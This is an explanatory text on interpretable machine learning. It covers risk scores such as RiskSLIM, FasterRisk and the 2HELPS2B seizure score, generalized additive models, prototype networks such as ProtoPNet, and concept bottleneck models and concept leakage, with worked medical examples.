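Trees and rule lists sort people into groups, but many tools that doctors and courts use add up evidence, with each fact about a person raising or lowering a total. A scoring system does this with a few small whole numbers, called points, so people can work out the total by hand. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves, which suit continuous measurements such as age but usually need a computer.

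### A score worked out by hand

Rudin and colleagues give this scoring system for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

Patients screen positive if their total is above 1, and may then need a diagnostic test. A 64-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 33 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she screens positive. With normal blood pressure she would score 0 and screen negative.

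Readers can also work out the rule behind the score from its points. A man screens positive if he is 60 or over, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. A woman screens positive if she meets at least two of three criteria: being 60 or over, having hypertension, and having a body mass index of at least 40. A specialist can dispute that rule without seeing any data. The rule would be much harder to spot if the points were 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8.

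A risk score is a scoring system with a table that converts each total into a probability. A panel of experts devised one called CHADS₂ to predict stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a past stroke or mini-stroke. The 75-year-old with a past mini-stroke scores 3, which the table converts to a risk of 5.9%, compared with 23.8% from the stroke rule list.

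Both models are easy to follow, yet their predicted risks differ by a factor of four, partly because they describe different groups of patients. The average risk in the rule list's insurance records was 14%, which is more than CHADS₂ gives for a score of 5. A doctor who relies on the percentages needs a well-calibrated model, meaning that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have a stroke.

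### Why rounding a regression fails

The obvious way to build a risk score from data is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Logistic regression converts a total s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a total of 0 means 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Rudin and colleagues give an example in which two variables have weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and all the others have weights between 0.05 and 0.31. Rounding turns the two large weights into 5 and 6 and the rest into 0, which removes the other variables from the score even though they may matter a great deal together. For a patient with ten risk factors weighted 0.25 each, this would lower the total by 2.5, enough to reduce a predicted risk of 58% to 10%.

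Builders often try to avoid this by scaling the weights up before rounding them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give the example of weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying them by 3.45 before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. This keeps every variable, in roughly the right proportion, but makes the totals more than three times too large for the formula. A total of 1.45, which means 81%, becomes 5, which means 99%.

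In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) measured the damage on public datasets, using models with at most five variables. Each cell below gives the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk), then the AUC. RiskSLIM is their own method.

| Task | Rounded | Scaled, then rounded | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 10.5%, 0.787 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 2.6%, 0.854 |
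| Rearrest after prison | 7.3%, 0.555 | 24.2%, 0.692 | 2.4%, 0.699 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5%, 0.832 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 5.0%, 0.843 |
| Spam email | 15.0%, 0.620 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 11.7%, 0.928 |

On the rearrest data, scaling and rounding ranks people almost as well as RiskSLIM does, but its predicted probabilities are off by 24 percentage points on average. The AUC doesn't reveal this error because it measures only ranking. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since refitting the conversion from totals to probabilities can correct some of the error. Ustun and Rudin found that refitting improved calibration but could not fix a poor ranking or scores where a higher total went with a lower observed risk.

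The weights are often distorted before anyone rounds them. To get a model with few variables, statisticians commonly add an ℓ1 penalty, γ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ...), which grows with the total size of the weights. In the simplest case, with squared error and unrelated variables, this penalty moves every weight towards zero by γ, stopping if the weight reaches zero. Suppose the unpenalised weights are 2.0, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.5. To keep only two variables, γ must be at least 0.6, which shrinks the two remaining weights to 1.4 and 0.9. The model now understates both effects, and the distortion grows as the builder asks for fewer variables.

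An ℓ0 penalty adds a fixed amount for each variable in the model, whatever the size of its weight, so it would leave the remaining weights at 2.0 and 1.5. Refitting the remaining variables without a penalty would also restore the size of their weights, but the ℓ1 penalty may have selected the wrong variables.

### How RiskSLIM searches

RiskSLIM chooses the variables and their whole-number points together, by minimising

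(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of variables used)

Here sᵢ is person i's total, and yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first term is the logistic loss, which is small when the probabilities fit the outcomes. If each of 20 variables can have any whole number of points from −5 to 5, there are 11²⁰ combinations, or about 670 billion billion.

Calculating the loss is slow because it involves every person in the data, but the loss has a helpful shape. Plotted against the points, it forms a bowl, and a flat surface that touches a bowl at one place never rises above it elsewhere. Such a surface is a cutting plane. Suppose the loss is 0.40 when age gets 2 points, and is falling there by 0.05 per extra point. The loss at 4 points then cannot be below 0.30. RiskSLIM uses many planes as a cheap substitute for the loss:

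1. Begin with the full range of points for every variable, and allow fractions for now.
2. Find the points that minimise the penalised loss according to the planes collected so far. This is a lower bound for the whole range.
3. If the answer contains a fraction, such as 2.4 points for age, divide the range into "at most 2" and "at least 3" and search each part.
4. If the answer contains only whole numbers, calculate the true loss there and add a new plane.
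5. Discard ranges by branch and bound, as in the search for optimal trees, until none remain.

The standard cutting-plane method instead solves the whole-number problem completely before adding each plane. On an artificial dataset with 20 variables and 50,000 cases, it stalled on the 86th round and still had a poor solution after six hours. RiskSLIM found a good solution in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

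Like the search for optimal trees, RiskSLIM's search also limits how far its result can be from the optimum, but it often runs out of time before proving the result optimal. With 20 minutes per dataset, it proved its five-variable scores optimal on two of six datasets. On the spam data, the lowest possible penalised loss could have been up to 28% below the one it found.

### How FasterRisk saves time

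FasterRisk gives up the proof of optimality and avoids the whole-number solver:

1. Build a model with fractional weights by adding one variable at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each size. There is no ℓ1 penalty to shrink the weights.
2. Swap single variables in and out to collect other models with nearly the same loss.
3. Scale each model by about 20 different multipliers. Round the weights one at a time, choosing each rounding to offset the errors of the earlier ones, and keep the best version.

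FasterRisk divides a total by the multiplier before converting it into a probability, so the points 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 can give almost the same probabilities as the original weights. The user sees only whole numbers and a conversion table.

With a 15-minute limit, RiskSLIM did not finish fitting any model with more than one variable on the FICO data, or more than two on the COMPAS data. FasterRisk finishes within minutes, and Liu and colleagues found that its scores also had higher AUCs. They attribute this to the multipliers, which let FasterRisk choose from many more models, so the higher AUCs do not show that its search is better than RiskSLIM's. FasterRisk's first step can miss two variables that are useful only together, as greedy tree-building can.

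### A seizure score in hospitals

Critically ill patients can have seizures with no visible signs. Doctors detect them with continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, but long recordings are expensive. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a score called 2HELPS2B from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals:

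- Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges: 2 points
- Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both sides: 1 point
- Isolated spikes or sharp waves: 1 point
- A repeating pattern faster than twice a second: 1 point
- Fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern: 1 point
- Any previous seizure: 1 point

In cross-validation, which tests a model on portions of the data held out from training, the score had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7%. A penalised logistic regression under the same limits ranked patients about as well, with an AUC of 0.821, but had a calibration error of 8.9%. A regression without those limits used 21 variables and had an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%. The simple score ordered about 18 fewer pairs of patients correctly out of every 1,000 than this larger regression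 did.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tested it on the records of 2,111 other patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Had a seizure, original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
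| Had a seizure, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804. The calibration error was 4.0%, which met the team's target of less than 5%, although the 95% confidence interval extended to 6.2%. At a score of 2, the predicted risk was too low in both groups. RiskSLIM has no multiplier, so each point must multiply the odds by 2.7, which forces the predicted risk to rise from 12% to 27% to 50%. A hospital could print 34% in the table for a score of 2 without changing the points.

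The 2020 study also used the score to recommend how long to monitor patients. Among those who scored 0 after the first hour and had not yet had a seizure, about 3% had one within 72 hours, so an hour of monitoring was enough. The study recommended 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for higher scores. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a three-site hospital system that put the score in its EEG reports to guide these decisions.

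In 2025, *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* extended the score to 670 routine EEGs at a hospital in Taiwan. Other uses need their own evidence, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* cautions against using the score alone to predict whether a patient will recover or die. Good predictions do not prove that patients fare better when doctors use the score to decide how long to monitor them.

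### From points to curves

The sleep apnoea score gives 0 points for a body mass index below 30, 2 points from 30 to 40, and 4 points from 40 upwards. Plotted on a graph, these points form a curve with two steps. A GAM allows a curve of any shape for each variable:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and f₁ is the curve for the first variable, x₁. The function g sets the scale. It can leave the prediction of a numerical outcome unchanged, and it usually converts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses. A scoring system is a GAM whose curves have only a few steps, all with whole-number heights.

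An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves from small decision trees. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay:

1. Predict the average stay, perhaps 5 days, for everyone.
2. Fit a small tree to the errors using age alone. If patients over 70 stay 2 days longer than predicted, add a small share of that, perhaps 1%, to the age curve. The curve rises by 0.02 days for those patients.
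3. Recalculate the errors, then do the same with the next variable, and so on through all of them.
4. Repeat the cycle, often thousands of times. Add up all the age trees to get one age curve, and do the same for every other variable.
5. Look for pairs of variables that jointly explain the remaining errors. Fit a term for each of the strongest pairs and display it as a heat map.

The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but nobody has to read them. Each tree uses only one variable, or two for a pair term, so the trees for a variable add up to a single curve. The prediction is exactly the sum of the curves, the pair terms and the constant.

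### Asthma and pneumonia

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues published an additive model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its curves showed asthma lowering the risk. Rudin and colleagues write that this was probably because asthma patients were in greater danger, so doctors gave them better care and fewer of them died.

Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma. It would kill 15% of patients with asthma under ordinary care, but extra care cuts that to 6%. The records contain the 6% but not the 15%. A model that predicts a low risk for asthma patients is accurate as long as they keep getting the extra care. If a hospital used the model to decide who could go home, it would send asthma patients home without the care that kept their risk low.

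Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital would not reveal this problem, because they received the same treatment. A doctor who looks at the asthma term can see it at once and set the term to zero or make it positive, although the records do not show the correct value. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the model might learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions, where it would be harder to notice. This error is easy to spot because any doctor would find the pattern odd, but another side effect of treatment could produce a plausible curve that nobody questions.

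### How the curves can mislead

A model can divide an effect between correlated variables in many ways. Suppose every asthma patient in the data uses an inhaler and nobody else does. Adding 1 to the inhaler's effect and subtracting 1 from asthma's would not change any prediction, so the data cannot determine either effect. An EBM tends to split the effect between the variables because it fits them in turn, which can make one strong effect look like two weak ones. A sparse model will probably keep one variable and make the other look irrelevant.

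Pair terms create a similar ambiguity. Suppose two drugs add 4 to a patient's total when taken together and nothing when taken separately. These two models make identical predictions:

| | Neither drug | One drug | Both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: constant and single-drug effects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A: pair term | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B: constant and single-drug effects | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model B: pair term | 1 | −1 | 1 |
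| Total for either model | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In model A neither drug has an effect by itself, while in model B each drug adds 2. Someone who reads only the single-drug effects would draw different conclusions from the two models. Builders can settle on one version by requiring the pair term to average zero both among patients who take a given drug and among those who don't. This requirement selects model B if all four combinations of the drugs are equally common, but a different version if they are not. A reader therefore has to look at each drug's effect and the pair term together.

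Curves built from trees are also jagged. A sudden jump at age 93 may reflect only a handful of patients, but some jumps are real. Rudin and colleagues cite a study that found a jump in mortality around retirement age, which a smooth curve would have hidden. Refitting the model on random samples of the data helps to distinguish real jumps from accidental ones, which are unlikely to keep appearing in the same place.

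### Simpler curves and expert constraints

An EBM with 50 variables has 50 curves, plus heat maps for pairs of variables, and few people will study them all. Boosting keeps adding to the curves, so it does not naturally leave variables out, and ℓ1 penalties distort very sparse curves just as they distort point scores. One alternative is to turn each measurement into yes-or-no questions and use FasterRisk to select a few. In one of its breast cancer scores, the curve for age has two steps, adding 1 point from 45 and another 3 from 60.

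Smoothing makes curves easier to read but can reduce accuracy. To model mortality, Rudin and colleagues suggest combining a smooth rise with age and a separate jump at retirement, but in 2021 people still had to design such combinations by hand. IGANN, one of the additive models that *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares, builds its curves from neural networks instead of trees, which avoids the steps that trees produce but does not identify which jumps are real.

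A builder can easily force a curve to rise by allowing only upward steps, which makes sense if doctors are sure that the risk increases with age. But this constraint can also hide a fault in the data. If Caruana's team had required that asthma never lower the risk, the asthma term would probably have been close to zero, and the effect of the extra care might have moved to a related variable.

Tabular foundation models offer a faster way to fit the curves. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 system in which a pretrained network takes a table as input and estimates all the curves in a single pass. Nobody can follow how the network produces the curves, but people can still inspect them and test them on new data. The paper's own system is readable in a different way, because each prediction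 is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases.

Speed matters because experts often discover what they want only after seeing a model. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes a web tool in which users choose an outcome and a list of variables, run RiskSLIM, and check the resulting score on different datasets. But RiskSLIM can take up to an hour on a dataset of moderate size, so each change can mean a long wait. FasterRisk returns many scores at once, so experts can compare them immediately. Two of its breast cancer scores had test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One subtracts points for an oval lesion, while the other does not use that shape and adds a point for being 45 or over.

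The doctors behind 2HELPS2B asked for a version that was quicker to use, with at most four variables, no more than two frequency cut-offs for any EEG pattern, and no known risk factor that lowered the predicted risk. RiskSLIM found the best score that met all these requirements, with an AUC of 0.801. Six methods based on rounding reached at most 0.745, so relying on them would have greatly overstated how much the requirements reduced the AUC. Allowing a fifth variable raised the AUC to 0.816, but the doctors decided the improvement did not justify the extra time needed to check that variable.

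## Can an image classifier reason through examples or named concepts?

Each line of the seizure score names something a doctor can look for, but the raw numbers in a photograph do not. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image consists of about 150,000 of them. The same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and the sky in the next, so using fewer pixels would not make a model easier to understand.

Designers therefore apply interpretability constraints at a later stage. A neural network first converts the pixels into quantities people can recognise, and a simpler calculation uses them to make a prediction. In a prototype network, the quantities are similarities to parts of known images. In a concept bottleneck model, they are scores for named concepts, such as "black wings" or "bone spur".

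### How ProtoPNet identifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a prototype network called ProtoPNet. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of at least 128 numbers describing one patch of the image.
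2. The model stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a training photograph, such as the head of one particular red-bellied woodpecker.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest of the 49 patches and converts its distance d into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite if the match is exact.
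4. For each species, the model multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype head and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these scores would add 10.9 to the total for that species. The user can look at each pair of patches and check the sum.

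Training has three stages, none of which requires anyone to mark the heads and wings in the photographs. First, the computer adjusts the network and the prototypes so that every photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, which gives the user a real picture to look at. Finally, it refits the weights with a penalty that pushes those on other species' prototypes towards zero. Without this penalty, the model might identify a woodpecker partly by its lack of resemblance to a gull.

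ProtoPNet identified the species correctly in between 76% and 80% of photographs cropped to the bird, depending on the convolutional network inside it. Its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points better to 3.5 points worse than that of the same networks without prototypes. Adding together the total scores from three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but left users with 30 prototypes per species to look at.

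Later prototype networks are more accurate. *Diverse by Design* (2026) reports 81.6% for a model that combines more varied prototypes with one of the original convolutional networks. The largest improvements came with vision transformers, a newer type of network. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) reached 91.9% in *Keeping Parts Honest*. Most of that improvement probably comes from the underlying network, because they had already reached 89.9% by attaching simple part prototypes to a large pretrained transformer without retraining it.

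### Similar to the network, or to a person?

ProtoPNet calculates its similarity score by comparing two lists of numbers. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this score can fail to match how similar the two pictures look to a user.

In their first experiment, they altered small areas of bird photographs by at most 8 of the 255 levels of brightness, a change people cannot notice. In one photograph, the network had matched a prototype head to the bird's head. After the change, it still named the right species, but it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score.

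In the second experiment, the researchers applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 species and left the other 100 species alone. Something similar could happen by accident if the training images came from two sources. They then gave the trained network a test photograph with and without compression. The two versions looked nearly the same to a person, but the similarity scores were much lower for the uncompressed one. The network was relying partly on traces of compression, although its explanation showed only one bird part next to another.

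The first experiment relies on deliberate tampering, and neural networks in general are vulnerable to that. The second is more worrying for a hospital, where scans of the sickest patients might come mainly from one machine. A user would notice if the classifier matched a head to a stomach, but not if a match depended on an invisible trace of the equipment. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found in *Birds look like cars* that a bird classifier could keep an accuracy of about 85% with prototypes taken from photographs of cars.

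Researchers have proposed several fixes. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for identifying which visual characteristics, such as colour or shape, a prototype responds to. The method could show a user that a "wing" prototype responds only to the colour blue, but its explanations are post hoc, so their faithfulness needs checking too.

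Builders can also measure the prototypes directly. Consistency is how reliably a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs, and stability is how well the match holds when noise is added. *OPAL* (2026) reports that removing two components from its model made both measures much worse but barely changed the accuracy, so a builder who checked only accuracy would miss the damage.

### Evidence from outside the part

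Vision transformers create a further problem because they split an image into patches, then combine information from all the patches in their self-attention layers. After a few layers, the numbers representing a wing patch also contain information about the head and the background, so a high score for the wing may depend on other parts of the image.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested how much this matters by running each region that a model uses in its explanations through the network separately. The table shows the percentage of birds identified correctly:

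| Model | Normal use | Separate regions | Separate regions, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, with a transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The problem is smaller than the middle column suggests, because the networks had never processed isolated regions in training. Retraining restored nearly all of PDiscoFormer's accuracy, so its regions contain most of the necessary information even though the original model did not rely on them alone. The other two models recovered much less. In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with a uniform colour, and ProtoPNet still assigned that part 84% of the original evidence.

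Their own model, IsoPartFormer, finds six parts of the object without part labels and processes each one separately. It computes a term for each part, using nothing outside that part, and a term for each of the 15 pairs of parts. The prediction is the sum of these 21 terms. The contributions it calculated for the parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects of removing them, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. Separating the parts reduced accuracy on the bird photographs by only 0.7 points.

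IsoPartFormer shows which part of the image the evidence came from, but not what the evidence was. If the wing region contained compression artifacts, the model could use them to classify the image, and the explanation would still list the wing as the evidence.

Fixing a bad prototype is also difficult. Rudin and colleagues describe a mammogram classifier with a prototype that shows text printed on the image. Deleting it would leave the diagnosis it supported with fewer prototypes than the others. In 2021 the researchers listed as open problems how to replace such a prototype without retraining the whole model, let doctors guide the choice of prototypes, and extend the method to video.

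### Predicting through named concepts

A user of ProtoPNet has to work out what two patches have in common. A concept bottleneck model gives the answer a name. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. The prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is a network that produces one score per concept, and f turns the scores into a prediction. Each training image needs a label for every concept as well as for the outcome. In joint training, the computer adjusts f and g together to minimise the total, over all training images, of

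L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term, the task loss, measures the error in the prediction. The second adds up the errors in the concept scores, where cⱼ is the true value of concept j. The constant λ sets how much the concept errors count.

Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3, using three concepts with the same range:

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × joint narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification

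The network gives scores of 2 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 0.5 for calcification, so the grade is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.3. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes that score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.5. This correction isn't possible in an ordinary network, because it has no single place where "bone spurs" is stored.

λ sets how much the concept error counts in the loss. In the same case, if the true grade is 1 and the true concept values are 2, 0 and 0, the squared error is 1.69 for the grade and 4.25 for the concepts. With λ = 1, the concept error makes up most of the loss. With λ = 0.01, it makes up about 2%, so training will do little to correct the spur score.

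Koh and colleagues used ten concepts for 36,369 knee X-rays and 112 for the bird photographs. They compared joint training with two alternatives that train g on the concepts first:

| Training method | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: f learns from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential: f learns from g's scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint: f and g learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
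| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, even the best concept model made more mistakes than the ordinary network. But when Koh and colleagues gave each species a typical background in training and changed it in testing, the joint model misidentified 48% of the birds and the ordinary network 63%.

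Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The experiment simulated these corrections by copying the true values from the dataset, so the result shows what a radiologist who made no mistakes could achieve. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, so that model was evidently using more than the named concepts to predict the grade.

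### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that its name does not describe. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed it by training X-ray models with only one concept at a time. They compared the typical errors with those of a predictor that used the concept's true value:

| Concepts used | True values | Independent model | Joint model |
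|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh concept only | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Tenth concept only | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| All ten | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The joint model was nearly as accurate with the tenth concept alone as with all ten. The true value of that concept predicts the grade poorly, so the model's score for it must have carried information from elsewhere in the X-ray.

Leakage can happen even if g never learns about the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without leakage.

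The extra information came from the scores being probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 might get 0.03 for "is a 4" and a 0 might get 0.001. Both scores mean no, but the difference between them helps identify the digit.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model labels for only two of the three concepts that an artificial task depended on. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999 by passing information about the missing concept through its scores for the other two.

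*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage could mislead a cancer specialist. A model recommends treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the concepts, so the tumour-grade score may carry some of that information. A specialist who corrects the grade would then unknowingly remove that information, and the recommendation could get worse.

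### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. In the digit example, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The measure can miss leakage in a model whose overall accuracy is below that best possible accuracy. The X-ray model with all ten concepts is less accurate than predictions from the true concept values, so the measure detects no leakage, yet the single-concept tests show that this kind of model leaks.

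Parisini and colleagues use two measures based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first compares how much a concept's score and its true value each reveal about the outcome. The second makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. Both measures were good predictors of how well models responded to corrections.

A low score is not always reassuring, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 on the first measure and an energy-based model scored 0.002. The energy-based model predicted the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts did not have to carry any hidden information.

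The most direct remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no before f uses it. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with rounded scores and independent training by definition cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because they found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Rounding limits the information in each concept, but many concepts together can still carry a lot. Rounding can also reduce accuracy, since some of the joint model's lead on the birds may have come from leakage.

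*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add unlabelled concepts to hold the extra information that would otherwise leak into the named ones. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this, the named concepts still leaked, and the unlabelled concepts did not reliably capture what was missing. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* limits the outcomes each concept can affect, and this reduced leakage in its experiments. Builders can also increase λ or ask experts for the missing concepts.

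Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and their accuracy often matches that of an ordinary network. But a list can hold more hidden information than a single score, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these models may be less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models.

### Concept whitening

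Even when a layer scores every concept correctly, information about each one can be spread across the whole layer. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to separate the concepts with a module that replaces one of a network's normalisation layers. The module makes the layer's outputs uncorrelated, then rotates them so that, for example, pictures of beds score highest on one axis and pictures of lamps on another. These example pictures can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images need no concept labels. The module did not reduce accuracy, and placing it at different depths shows how a network gradually learns a concept.

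Uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². Mahinpei and colleagues applied concept whitening to handwritten digits and could still predict each of their three concepts from any axis. Real concepts are also often correlated with each other. Beds and lamps tend to appear in the same rooms, so two uncorrelated axes cannot both match them exactly.

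The method also leaves some axes unnamed to hold whatever the chosen concepts do not cover. Naming all 500 axes of a large layer would require example pictures of 500 concepts and make training slow.

### How much of the model can people read?

Rudin and colleagues call a model fully interpretable if people can understand all its calculations, as with a small decision tree, and partially interpretable if they can understand only some. Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are partially interpretable because an ordinary deep network still computes the prototype similarities or concept scores, and nobody can follow how it does so.

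Even the final step is not always readable. ProtoPNet and the bird model of Koh and colleagues use a weighted sum, but Koh and colleagues' X-ray model used a small three-layer network. They also tried a linear version, which would be easier to read, but it responded less well to corrections, for reasons they could not explain. With the three-layer network, a radiologist can still change one of the ten concepts at a time and see what happens to the grade.

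*This looks like what?* (2025) gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The first two are built into the design, but whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on what the network learned. The compression experiment shows that a picture of a wing may not fully show what a prototype matches.

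Rudin and colleagues reply that people do not need to follow the whole path from pixels to concepts, because they can check the result by eye. A radiologist who sees "bone spur: yes" can look for the spur. This is an advantage over a saliency map, which has no named concepts to check. Koh and colleagues also found that bottleneck models identified the bird concepts more accurately, with a 3% error rate, compared with 9% when they looked for the concepts in an ordinary network after training.

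With this check, the radiologist can catch a wrong concept, but not a correct one that leaks extra information. If the spur is there, the radiologist will approve a score of 0.93 without knowing that 0.93 and 0.97 lead to different grades for reasons unrelated to spurs. Rounding the score would remove that difference. Prototypes have no equally simple fix. Finding out whether users notice bad matches requires user tests, which a later section covers.

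### Who labels the concepts?

Labelling 112 concepts in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements. Koh and colleagues argue that the effort can be reasonable in medicine, because a doctor already reading an X-ray can note a few more details, and good concepts can reduce the number of X-rays needed.

Giving every bird of a species the same concept labels can undermine the method. Koh and colleagues did this because the original labels contained mistakes, using a majority vote within each species. A network can then learn to recognise the species first and infer the wing colour from it, which reverses the intended order. Margeloiu and colleagues found that saliency maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs, which fits this account, though they acknowledge that saliency methods may be poorly suited to the task.

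Language models can now supply the concepts. In a label-free concept bottleneck model, a language model proposes descriptions of each category, and a second network, trained to match images with text, scores how well each description fits each image. Nobody has to label the concepts in each image, so the method scales to datasets as large as ImageNet, which has more than a million images.

Like other continuous scores, these can leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this by scrambling the concepts, which should reduce a model that relies on their meaning to guessing. The label-free model leaked strongly, because its final layer could recover the category from the exact values of the scores. Checking the labels does not solve the problem, because even accurate concepts can leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes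 this point with the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male".

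## What can be made interpretable without labels, or by imposing known laws?

A concept bottleneck works only if a person or a language model can name the concepts, and sometimes nobody knows them. Rudin and colleagues give the example of metamaterials, which engineers make by repeating a small pattern of stiff and soft material. A neural network can predict from the pattern whether the material will block waves of certain frequencies, but scientists don't know which shapes in the pattern matter and would like to learn them from the network.

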